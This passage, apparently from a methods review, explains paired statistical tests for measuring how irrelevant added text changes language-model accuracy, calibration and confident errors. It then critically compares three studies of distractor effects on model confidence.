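The two tests above leave out how the flips in accuracy relate to the new confident errors. A table of transitions shows this. Here is one table that fits all the numbers, with 0.9 as the threshold for a confident error:

| Clean arm | Right when distracted | Hesitantly wrong when distracted | Confidently wrong when distracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 740 | 45 | 55 | 840 |
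| Hesitantly wrong | 35 | 80 | 15 | 130 |
| Confidently wrong | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 780 | 130 | 90 | 1,000 |

Of the 70 new confident errors, 55 had been right answers in the clean arm. The other 15 were already wrong, so they don't affect accuracy, but a company that used to catch them because of their low confidence would now miss them. With the same totals and the same two McNemar results, the number that had been right could be anything from 0 to 70. Every study of this kind should therefore publish the table, with an extra row and column if the model sometimes declines to answer.

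The table also lets readers choose the denominator. The 55 answers that went from right to confidently wrong are 5.5% of all items but 6.5% of those that were right in the clean arm. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026), a study of how a model responds to an incorrect table of information, reports both kinds of rate with raw counts and keeps a full three-by-three table for each condition.

### The paired bootstrap

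ECE and AUROC are not averages of one number per item, so neither has a simple interval like the one above. The paired bootstrap works for both by imitating the act of drawing a new set of questions:

1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each draw, take both versions of the item, with their answers and confidence scores.
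3. Compute ECE and AUROC in each arm, using the same bin edges every time, and subtract the clean value from the distracted one.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling the clean and distracted versions separately would lose the benefit of pairing. The number of bootstrap repetitions also matters a little. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, found that 2,000 repetitions reliably give only the first significant digit of an interval, while 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

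A change in ECE is often harder to establish than a change in confidence. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare two confidence scores across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Mean confidence clearly differed in all 15, but ECE clearly differed in only 11. The other four all used a set of 466 questions.

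Resampling also increases ECE's upward bias, because it adds a second round of chance error. In the confident case, the resampled shifts center near 0.068, below the measured shift of 0.077, so the interval is too low. The interval for the signed confidence gap, which doesn't have this bias, should be reported next to it.

For AUROC, the bootstrap has the advantage of working even when the two arms contain different errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* relied on this to compare how well confidence predicted a model's correctness and its later decision to abstain. It used the same resampled trials for both AUROCs and fixed 0.05 in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. But even the bootstrap is unreliable with very few errors. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an AUROC only if each of the two groups has at least ten responses, which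 seems a sensible minimum.

### Wilcoxon and DeLong

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits the narrower question of whether irrelevant text tends to raise or lower confidence. It ranks the changes in confidence on each item by size, regardless of direction, and compares the total rank of the rises with that of the falls. It works well with scores that bunch near the top of the scale. In their study of medical questions with warnings, Tahermazandarani and colleagues used it for stated confidence and McNemar's test for accuracy.

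Ranking the changes assumes that their sizes are comparable. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives the example of a pain scale, on which the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. Similarly, moving from 0.50 to 0.55 and from 0.94 to 0.99 are both rises of 0.05 in confidence, but the second cuts the stated chance of error from 6% to 1%. The usual version of the test also drops items with no change, so if a model gives the same score on 950 of 1,000 items, the result describes only the other 50.

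The Wilcoxon test is a bad choice for squared errors, the per-item differences behind the Brier score. Suppose irrelevant text raises the confidence of 700 right answers from 0.95 to 0.97 and turns 60 right answers into wrong ones, all at 0.97. The Wilcoxon test would indicate that the scores improved, because there are 700 small improvements and only 60 large losses, but the average Brier score gets worse by 0.055. The mean difference and its interval are the right summary for squared errors.

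DeLong's method is the standard test for comparing two AUROCs, and it is much faster than a bootstrap. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, designed it for several tests performed on the same people. In that setting, a patient's disease status is the same for every test, but here an answer can be right in one arm and wrong in the other. pROC's *Are two ROC curves paired?* treats two curves as paired only if their lists of outcomes are identical. In the table above, the outcomes differ on 140 items, so the two curves would not count as paired.

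The method can still compare stated confidence with token probability on the same answers in one arm. It can also compare the clean and distracted scores on the 860 items that were right in both arms or wrong in both. An analyst should not extend the test to all the items by using the clean arm's marks for both arms, because the distracted arm's AUROC would then measure how well distracted confidence predicts whether the clean answers are right.

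### Flips without any added text

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order changes the rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities also vary from run to run, though less when they are close to 0 or 1. A confidence score based on them will therefore vary somewhat.

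Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model under study and can make the estimate less precise. For example, if a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero makes each rate exactly 0 or 1. This triples the part of the variance that sampling more answers per question can't remove.

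Some answers change between runs by chance. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right 70% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 84%. Between two runs without irrelevant text, about 42 answers will go from right to wrong and another 42 from wrong to right. If 140 answers change in either direction when irrelevant text is added, attributing all of them to the text would overstate its effect, because about 84 changes would be expected without it.

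The fall in accuracy doesn't need to be corrected for chance flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel on average and McNemar's test accounts for the remaining random variation. Any measure that ignores the direction of flips or picks out the worst cases does need correction.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Instability and Worst-tail Degradation, the two measures that Zhang and colleagues used, are both of this kind. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its success rates in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average, with no added text at all. Picking the worst tenth of the questions then collects the unluckiest ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise floor, the value that chance alone would produce, as follows:

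1. Take only the 20 clean attempts at each question.
2. Draw from them at random to make one imitation clean group and ten imitation distracted groups, one for each text. Any difference between these groups is pure chance.
3. Compute Instability and Worst-tail Degradation from the imitation groups as if they were real.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results to get the noise floor.
5. Subtract the floor from the values measured in the real experiment.

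The correction for noise is large. GPT-5.4's measured worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro was 36.8 points, of which 10.6 were noise, leaving 26.2. GPT-5.5's measured loss on Humanity's Last Exam was 16.9 points and the noise floor was 12.6, so chance could account for about three quarters of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues caution that subtracting the floor gives a biased estimate of the effect. It probably removes too much. If irrelevant text truly lowers a question's success rate by 60 points, chance makes the measured loss sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, but adds almost nothing on average.

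Their split-sample check avoids the subtraction. They randomly divided each question's clean attempts into two halves, did the same with the distracted attempts, and calculated the change separately in each half. They used one half to pick the worst tenth of the questions and the other to measure the loss on them. Bad luck on a question in the first half doesn't make bad luck in the second more likely. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random divisions.

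GPT-5.4's loss on MMLU-Pro was 29.0 points, with an interval of 19.9 to 38.1. The split-sample loss was higher than the noise-corrected loss in 31 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, which fits the suspicion that subtraction is too strict. But the questions that looked worst in one half may not actually be the worst, so the split-sample method can also understate the loss in the true worst tenth.

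The same idea works for confident errors. An experimenter can do two clean runs, count the items that are confident errors only in the second, and compare that count with the 70 that are confident errors only in the distracted arm.

### Selecting items by one clean answer

Many studies keep only the questions that a model answered correctly without the added text, because only those answers can change from right to wrong, and report how many it gets wrong once the text is added. But some of the correct answers may have been lucky, and the model could miss those questions on a second try even without the added text. Measured accuracy can therefore fall even if the added text has no effect.

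In one clean run, the earlier model with 84% accuracy gets 840 questions right, including 700 that it always gets right and 140 that it is uncertain about. If the experimenter asks those 840 questions again, still with nothing added, the model will get about 700 + 0.7 × 140 = 798 right. Accuracy on the selected questions falls from 100% to 95% without any distraction. The matching gain of 42 right answers is among the 160 questions that the experimenter threw away.

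*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) uses this kind of selection for its main measure, which is how often a misleading hint makes a model abandon a right answer. It acknowledges that one right answer to the neutral prompt doesn't prove stable knowledge.

Using one clean run to select the items and a second as the baseline removes the artificial fall. In the table of transitions, 740 of the 840 selected items stay right in the distracted arm, an apparent loss of 11.9 points. In a second clean run, 798 would be right, so the loss from that baseline is 6.9 points. Selecting items by confidence causes the same artificial fall, because unusually high scores in one run tend to be lower in the next.

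### Several passages and several models

If an experimenter pairs each of 1,000 questions with five irrelevant passages, the distracted arm has 5,000 answers, but they are not independent. If one passage disrupts a question, the others may well disrupt it too. If the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,667 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation makes the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of 1.7. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each text, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

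The simplest remedy is to average each question's results over its passages, then treat the 1,000 averages as the data. In a bootstrap, the experimenter draws whole questions and keeps every version of each. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) resamples whole groups of records to compare AUROCs. Questions that share a source text should stay together too.

If every question uses the same five irrelevant passages, adding questions won't show whether the result holds for other passages. A claim about irrelevant text in general needs many passages and should include the result for each one.

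A similar limit applies to models. Testing one model on 10,000 questions gives a lot of evidence about that model but little about others, especially as Zhang and colleagues found that the questions models start getting wrong vary from model to model. If the claim covers models in general, each model contributes one number, its average change. With five models, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five get worse. With eight models, the minimum is 0.008, but if four come from one company, those four are hardly independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a random-effects model that accounts for variation between language models and between questions together.

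Testing many models, datasets and thresholds also makes false alarms more likely. Among 20 independent tests with no real effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's method, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues used, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails. That one and all the larger ones count as not significant. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every comparison it runs, so a user can't correct only for the ones that look interesting. Naming one main result in advance, such as the high-confidence error rate at 0.9, reduces the problem by cutting the number of tests.

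### How many pairs are enough

Before running the experiment, the experimenter should work out the smallest rise it could reliably detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that for McNemar's test this depends on the number of items and on how often the two sets of results agree. A common goal is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. Miller's formula, applied to high-confidence errors, gives

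N = 7.85 × (d − r²) / r²,

where r is the rise to detect and d is the share of items that are high-confidence errors in exactly one arm.

Suppose the rate is 3% in the clean arm and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 5%. If 2% of items are high-confidence errors in both arms, then 1% are high-confidence errors only in the clean arm and 3% only in the distracted arm, so d is 0.04. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0396 / 0.0004, or about 780 pairs. With a separate, unrelated set of questions for each arm, the experiment would need about 1,500 questions per arm. With 500 pairs, it could reliably detect a rise of 2.5 percentage points or more.

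The required number of pairs depends heavily on d, which the experimenter has to guess or measure in a trial run. If no item is a high-confidence error in both arms, d is 0.08 and the study needs about 1,560 pairs, so pairing no longer helps. Allowing for 20 tests causes a similar increase, from the original 780 pairs to about 1,480 at the strictest Holm cutoff of 0.0025.

Asking each question several times can partly replace adding more questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to them, and finds that the noise in the answers is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 with it. With pairing and several answers averaged per problem,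 2 to 4 points are enough. Wang's data cover only correctness, so the gain for confident errors could be smaller or larger. A trial run with a few dozen questions, each asked ten times in each arm, would give a rough estimate of that gain.

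## What paired studies have found

Three studies compared answers to the same questions with and without added text, and their findings on confidence seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence rose. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) found that models made many more mistakes on economics problems yet rated them as slightly easier. *Lost in the Noise* reported a rise in entropy, which it interpreted as a loss of confidence. These results are hard to compare because only Liu and colleagues collected a confidence score for each answer.

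### Irrelevant passages beside the right one

Liu and colleagues gave each model a question and a passage that contained the answer. In the distracted condition, they added two passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be irrelevant to the question. The models reasoned step by step, answered, and stated a confidence from 0% to 100%. The study used 800 questions each from Natural Questions (real search queries), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from different articles) and StrategyQA, and 150 from Bamboogle, which also requires combining facts.

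The paired results cover two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. Average stated confidence rose in both when the irrelevant passages were present. The table gives ECE, then AUROC. The distracted values are averages over three runs, with the useful passage first, second or third.

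| Questions | Llama, clean | Llama, distracted | DeepSeek, clean | DeepSeek, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.139 / 0.688 | 0.195 / 0.556 | 0.144 / 0.576 | 0.160 / 0.575 |
| HotpotQA | 0.117 / 0.693 | 0.197 / 0.527 | 0.144 / 0.567 | 0.155 / 0.559 |
| StrategyQA | 0.046 / 0.679 | 0.110 / 0.567 | 0.063 / 0.719 | 0.079 / 0.731 |
| Bamboogle | 0.071 / 0.675 | 0.150 / 0.546 | 0.079 / 0.750 | 0.088 / 0.559 |
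| Average | 0.093 / 0.684 | 0.163 / 0.549 | 0.108 / 0.653 | 0.120 / 0.606 |

Llama's ECE and AUROC both got worse on all four sets. Its confidence predicted errors only weakly in the clean arm and barely at all in the distracted arm. The DeepSeek model's ECE barely changed, and nearly all of the drop in its average AUROC came from Bamboogle, the smallest set. On the other three sets, its AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less.

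Liu and colleagues give margins of error of ±0.035 for the larger sets and ±0.08 for Bamboogle. These match 0.98/√N, the widest margin for a simple percentage, so they don't account for how few wrong answers there may have been, which strongly affects the margin for an AUROC. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, the margin would be about ±0.06 for the larger sets and ±0.13 for Bamboogle. Llama's falls of 0.11 to 0.17 on the larger sets are still hard to attribute to chance. The DeepSeek model's fall on Bamboogle is less certain. Its AUROC there was 0.641 with the useful passage first and 0.489 with it last, and all three runs are compared with the same clean run, so a clean result that was high by chance would exaggerate every fall.

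The main text of the paper gives different numbers. Averaged over Natural Questions and Bamboogle, AUROC falls by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model, but it isn't obvious whether these are percentage points or relative changes. They are probably points, meaning falls of 0.086 and 0.157, because the ECE figures beside them can only be points. For example, the main text reports that contradictory passages raise Llama's ECE by 31.6%, while the appendix shows it rising from 0.105 to 0.449, a relative increase of more than 300%.

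On the same two sets, however, the appendix reports falls of 0.131 for Llama and 0.096 for the DeepSeek model, or 19% and 14.5% in relative terms. Neither the absolute nor the relative falls match the main comparison, and the ranking of the two models is reversed. The main comparison may come from separate runs, since Liu and colleagues shuffled the passages there but fixed their order in the appendix.

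The plots for this experiment show ECE, AUROC and average confidence but not accuracy, which makes the rise in ECE hard to interpret. If Llama was overconfident at every confidence level in both arms, its ECE rise of 0.070 equals the rise in mean confidence plus the fall in accuracy. A two-point rise in confidence would then imply a five-point fall in accuracy. For the DeepSeek model, whose ECE rose by 0.013, the same two-point rise would imply a slight increase in accuracy. These results are also not enough to calculate the number of high-confidence errors.

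### Length, marking and missing evidence

The distracted arm had three passages instead of one, and there was no version with neutral filler. Another result suggests that the extra length mattered. Liu and colleagues also tested passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer. If models were confusing the added text with the evidence, these passages should have done more harm than unrelated ones. For Llama they did slightly less, with an average ECE of 0.142 and an AUROC of 0.580, and for the DeepSeek model the two kinds did about equal harm. Similarly, Levy and colleagues found that their book passages reduced accuracy more than text that looked like the task.

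Liu and colleagues suggest that models become falsely certain when they are given more information, even when it is useless. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit another: longer inputs reduce accuracy without lowering confidence.

Marking could also have affected AUROC. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer word for word. With the supporting passage present, the models probably got most questions right, so a few correct answers in different words could make up a large share of the apparent errors. High confidence in those answers would be justified, but marking them wrong would lower AUROC in both arms and make small changes harder to trust.

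Ties are another possible cause, because the paper's formula for AUROC counts a tie as a failure. If the software used this formula, irrelevant text that raised most answers to the same score would lower AUROC by much more than it should.

Llama's confidence best separated its correct answers from its wrong ones when it was given only irrelevant passages, with an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.684 for the supporting passage alone and 0.549 for the mixture. Perhaps a model without evidence assigns higher confidence to the questions it can answer than to those it can't, but assigns high confidence to nearly everything once it is given a passage containing the answer. However, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was worse without evidence, at 0.273.

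Real search results were worse still for calibration. With three retrieved passages, average ECE ranged from 0.409 to 0.583 across four models and two search methods. Those passages sometimes lacked the answer, so a test that uses real search results mixes the effect of irrelevant text with the effect of missing evidence. (Liu and colleagues went on to reduce ECE by training models to judge each passage before stating a confidence.)

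Passages that supported a wrong answer raised average ECE to about 0.49 in both models, while average stated confidence on the two plotted sets stayed close to its clean level. These passages are not irrelevant context, but the result shows how little stated confidence can change when calibration worsens.

### A red herring in economics problems

Akimitsu built a set of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. The distracted version of each problem contains a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. A typical problem has 226 words, and a typical red herring has 37. Half of the prompts also asked for a complete explanation, which made four versions of each problem. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, and 45,402 of the 45,600 planned answers were graded.

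The models got 58.7% of the clean problems right. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.6. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, well within its margin of error. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but the red herring lowered it by about as much either way.

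The written explanations gave readers little warning that an answer was wrong. When Akimitsu asked for one, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose answer followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. In the pencil example, a model might explain neatly that 96 pencils plus 5 shelves makes 101.

The experiment is a good test of accuracy. The repeated answers average out much of the random variation, and the margins of error account for the choice of problems and models. A second grading model agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample. The loss was larger, at 21 points, where a fixed rule could mark the answers, so grading errors are an unlikely explanation. The red herrings were also short, which makes length a less likely cause than in the work of Liu and colleagues. Length can't be ruled out, though, because Zhang,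 Koyejo and Yang found that even ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers.

The main weaknesses are that each problem has only one red herring and that the problems are private. Akimitsu shares them only with researchers who ask, to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't check that every red herring leaves the answer unchanged. A faulty pair that cut accuracy on its problem from 59% to zero could add about one point to the average loss. Explaining the whole effect would take about a dozen such pairs, which seems unlikely, but two or three could easily exaggerate it.

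### Whether reasoning helped

The table groups the models by whether they produced separate reasoning before answering. The consistency score is 1 if a model gives the same answer all five times and falls by 0.2 each time the answer changes from one run to the next. The last column gives the estimated effect of the red herring on that score.

| Model type | Models | Clean accuracy | Distracted accuracy | Share of right answers lost | Change in consistency |
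|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 17% | −0.015 |
| Can reason, but off by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 23% | +0.009 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 31% | +0.017 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the groups' losses of 11.4, 12.8 and 13.9 percentage points don't differ detectably. But models without a reasoning mode lost nearly twice as large a share of their originally correct answers as models that reason by default. Both descriptions are accurate. An operator counting extra mistakes per hundred questions would see little difference between the groups.

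The compared models also differ in much more than reasoning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang instead turned reasoning on within one model, GPT-5.4, and found that it made answers considerably more stable. That is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, although they added nonsense words rather than a plausible red herring.

According to Akimitsu, models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer across runs, while reasoning models' answers vary. The differences are statistically clear but very small. A fall of 0.015 in the consistency score means one extra change of answer in about 13 sets of five runs. The score counts repeated right and wrong answers alike. Because accuracy fell while consistency rose, Akimitsu infers that the wrong answers became more repeatable.

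Temperature settings may explain part of the pattern. Akimitsu requested a temperature of zero for every model, but OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 ignore that setting. If a red herring lowers the probability of a model's top answer from 95% to 60%, a model that still samples its answers will give other answers more often, while a model that actually runs at temperature zero will keep giving the same one. The same loss of certainty could therefore show up only in the models that ignore the setting.

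For the same reason, this consistency score can't stand in for the agreement score as a measure of confidence.

### Easier is not the same as more confident

Akimitsu bases the "more confident" in the title on difficulty ratings. In a separate call, each model rated the difficulty of every version of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The red herring lowered the average rating by 0.18 (p = 0.071, 95% interval −0.38 to +0.02). Ratings of the clean problems had a standard deviation of 2.12, so the drop is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Akimitsu says the finding rests on the direction of the change, not its size.

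Even a large change in these ratings wouldn't show that models were more confident in wrong answers, because the ratings describe the question, not the model's answer. A model could rate a problem as slightly easier with the red herring and still be less sure of its answer. The ratings also predicted success poorly, with a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy on the clean problems.

The ratings are more useful for showing which problems the red herring affected. Akimitsu divided the problems into four groups by each model's rating of the clean version. With the red herring added, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 49.0% in the group rated easiest and from 38.1% to 32.0% in the group rated hardest. If an operator had left unchecked every problem that a model rated 4 or lower, the share of wrong answers among those problems would have risen from 33% to 51%.

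Losses were smaller on harder problems partly because a model can't lose accuracy on problems it never solves. In the hardest group, 42.3% of the combinations of model and problem had no right answer in ten clean attempts, compared with 14.2% in the easiest. With every combination included, each extra point of rated difficulty reduced the loss by 1.8 percentage points. After Akimitsu removed the combinations with no right answers, this reduction shrank to about 1.4 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. It was 0.9 points among combinations in which the model solved the problem at least half the time.

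The pattern is probably real but weaker than it appears across the four groups. The hardest group had fewer right answers to lose, but that explains only part of the difference, because the easiest group lost 26% of its right answers and the hardest lost 16%.

Removing combinations that a model rarely solved also raised the average loss, from 12.6 points to as much as 21.4. Part of that increase is artificial, because the same clean attempts were used both to choose which combinations to keep and to set the baseline. Using ten attempts instead of one makes this problem much smaller but doesn't remove it.

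### Rising entropy with more distractors

*Lost in the Noise* tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, in areas including retrieval, mathematics, science and tool use. The researchers added random documents, random chat histories or "hard" distractors, which resemble the question but are supposed to be useless for answering it. For most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors. A language model then checked whether these distractors changed the answer or gave it away, and this check removed 2.7% of the questions.

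The retrieval tasks used misleading passages from the datasets, some of which may support a different answer. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 with hard distractors but only to 85.0 with random documents. On a set of competition mathematics problems, hard distractors lowered its score only from 87.7 to 83.2. The results for hard distractors therefore probably reflect both distraction and conflicting evidence.

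The paper's most dramatic reported result is that hard distractors cut the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 80.6%. That average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and the model's score on a customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a 45% drop, which is still very large.

For the confidence analysis, the researchers used only hard distractors and increased their number from zero to ten. They estimated each token's entropy from its ten most likely alternatives, then based the score on the ten tokens with the highest entropy. The score rose steadily with the number of distractors. The paper doesn't name the model used for this analysis.

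A score based on the ten highest token entropies can rise just because a response is longer. Suppose one token in every 100 has an entropy of 1.5 and the rest have 0.1. A response of 500 tokens has five high-entropy tokens, so its ten highest values average 0.80. A response of 1,000 tokens has ten, so its ten highest values average 1.50. The average over all tokens is 0.114 in both cases, so the model is no less certain per token in the longer response.

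Models in this study wrote longer responses with hard distractors than with none, and they reasoned for longer when a distractor was more similar to the question. Longer responses could explain some of the rise in entropy, although the paper doesn't show how response length changed between one distractor and ten. The input also grew with the number of distractors, so their content wasn't the only thing that changed.

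The tokens with the highest entropy may also have little to do with the answer. A reasoning model might split its probability between "so" and "therefore", or between different steps to try first, and still put almost all of its probability on one number when it writes its answer, whether that is 96 or 101.

### What an average hides

Even if the entropy score did measure confidence in the answer, its average could rise just because the model made more mistakes. For example, a model might always have a confidence of 0.90 in right answers and 0.60 in wrong ones. If distractors lower its accuracy from 80% to 50%, its mean confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.75, even though its confidence in wrong answers hasn't changed. If its confidence in wrong answers rose to 0.70, the mean would still fall, to 0.80.

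*Lost in the Noise* splits its attention results by whether the answer was right, but not its entropy results. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. On simple arithmetic problems with misleading added sentences, Qwen3-4B-Thinking paid much more attention to those sentences when it got the answer wrong. This might help detect errors, but attention isn't a confidence score, and one small model is weak evidence.

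The researchers also generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With hard distractors, longer answers were consistently less accurate. A score that rises with length might therefore flag some wrong answers simply because they are longer. Testing this would require an AUROC within the distracted arm, which can't be calculated from the average entropy.

### Why the results differ

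The table compares how the three studies approached confidence.

| | Liu and colleagues | Akimitsu | *Lost in the Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Factual questions with a supporting passage | Graduate microeconomics problems | Questions from several of 11 datasets |
| Added text | Two unrelated passages | One short red herring | Up to ten texts that resemble the question |
| Measure | Stated confidence in the answer | Rated difficulty of the problem | Highest token entropies in the response |
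| Models | Two open models with 8 billion parameters | 38 open and closed models | Not named for the entropy test |
| Result | Confidence rose | Problems seemed slightly easier | Entropy rose |

All three results could hold for the same model on the same question. The model might rate the pencil problem as easy when asked in advance. It might then split its probability between answers that use the five shelves and answers that ignore them, which would raise its entropy. It might still write 101 and state a confidence of 95%. This is quite plausible, since stated confidence is often much higher than token probability on the same items.

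The choice of measure is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the kind of text added. The text could matter, because unrelated passages don't suggest a different answer and may make the existing one look better researched, while hard distractors could make a model less confident. But Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence also rose with passages on the same topic as the question, which are the closest thing in their experiment to hard distractors.

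The effect of irrelevant context also depends on the model. Soudani and colleagues found that, among answers that stayed the same, adding a random document raised entropy for one small model and lowered it for another. The two models that Liu and colleagues tested also differed greatly in how much their calibration and error detection worsened. There may be no general answer to whether irrelevant text makes language models more or less confident.

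The best evidence that irrelevant text weakens the link between confidence and correctness comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose AUROC fell on all four sets of questions, wherever the useful passage was placed. Akimitsu provides much broader evidence, from 38 models, that plausible irrelevant text causes errors, but no evidence about confidence in those errors. The entropy result is compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change in the number of confident errors.

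### Newer models

None of these studies reports ECE, AUROC or high-confidence errors under irrelevant text for the leading models of late 2026. Akimitsu tested 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tested GPT-5.5, but neither project measured confidence in the answers. The paired calibration results come from two much smaller, older models. Newer models lose less accuracy to some kinds of irrelevant text, so they might make fewer confident errors, though they might be just as confident in the errors that remain.

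Recent work on calibration with retrieved passages often has a different aim. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer or decline, penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. They measured confidence as the average probability of the response tokens. Before training, ECE ranged from 0.147 to 0.513 across three question sets, and many of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on Natural Questions had a confidence above 0.8.

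Every question came with five retrieved passages, so no condition excluded irrelevant context. Some of the passages were probably irrelevant, but their effect can't be separated from the effects of question difficulty or missing evidence. The training reduced average ECE by 30.8%, measured only on the questions the models chose to answer. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on those questions was 69% after training, compared with 43% when the untrained model was prompted to decline if unsure. An accuracy gain that large can lower an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence doesn't fall.
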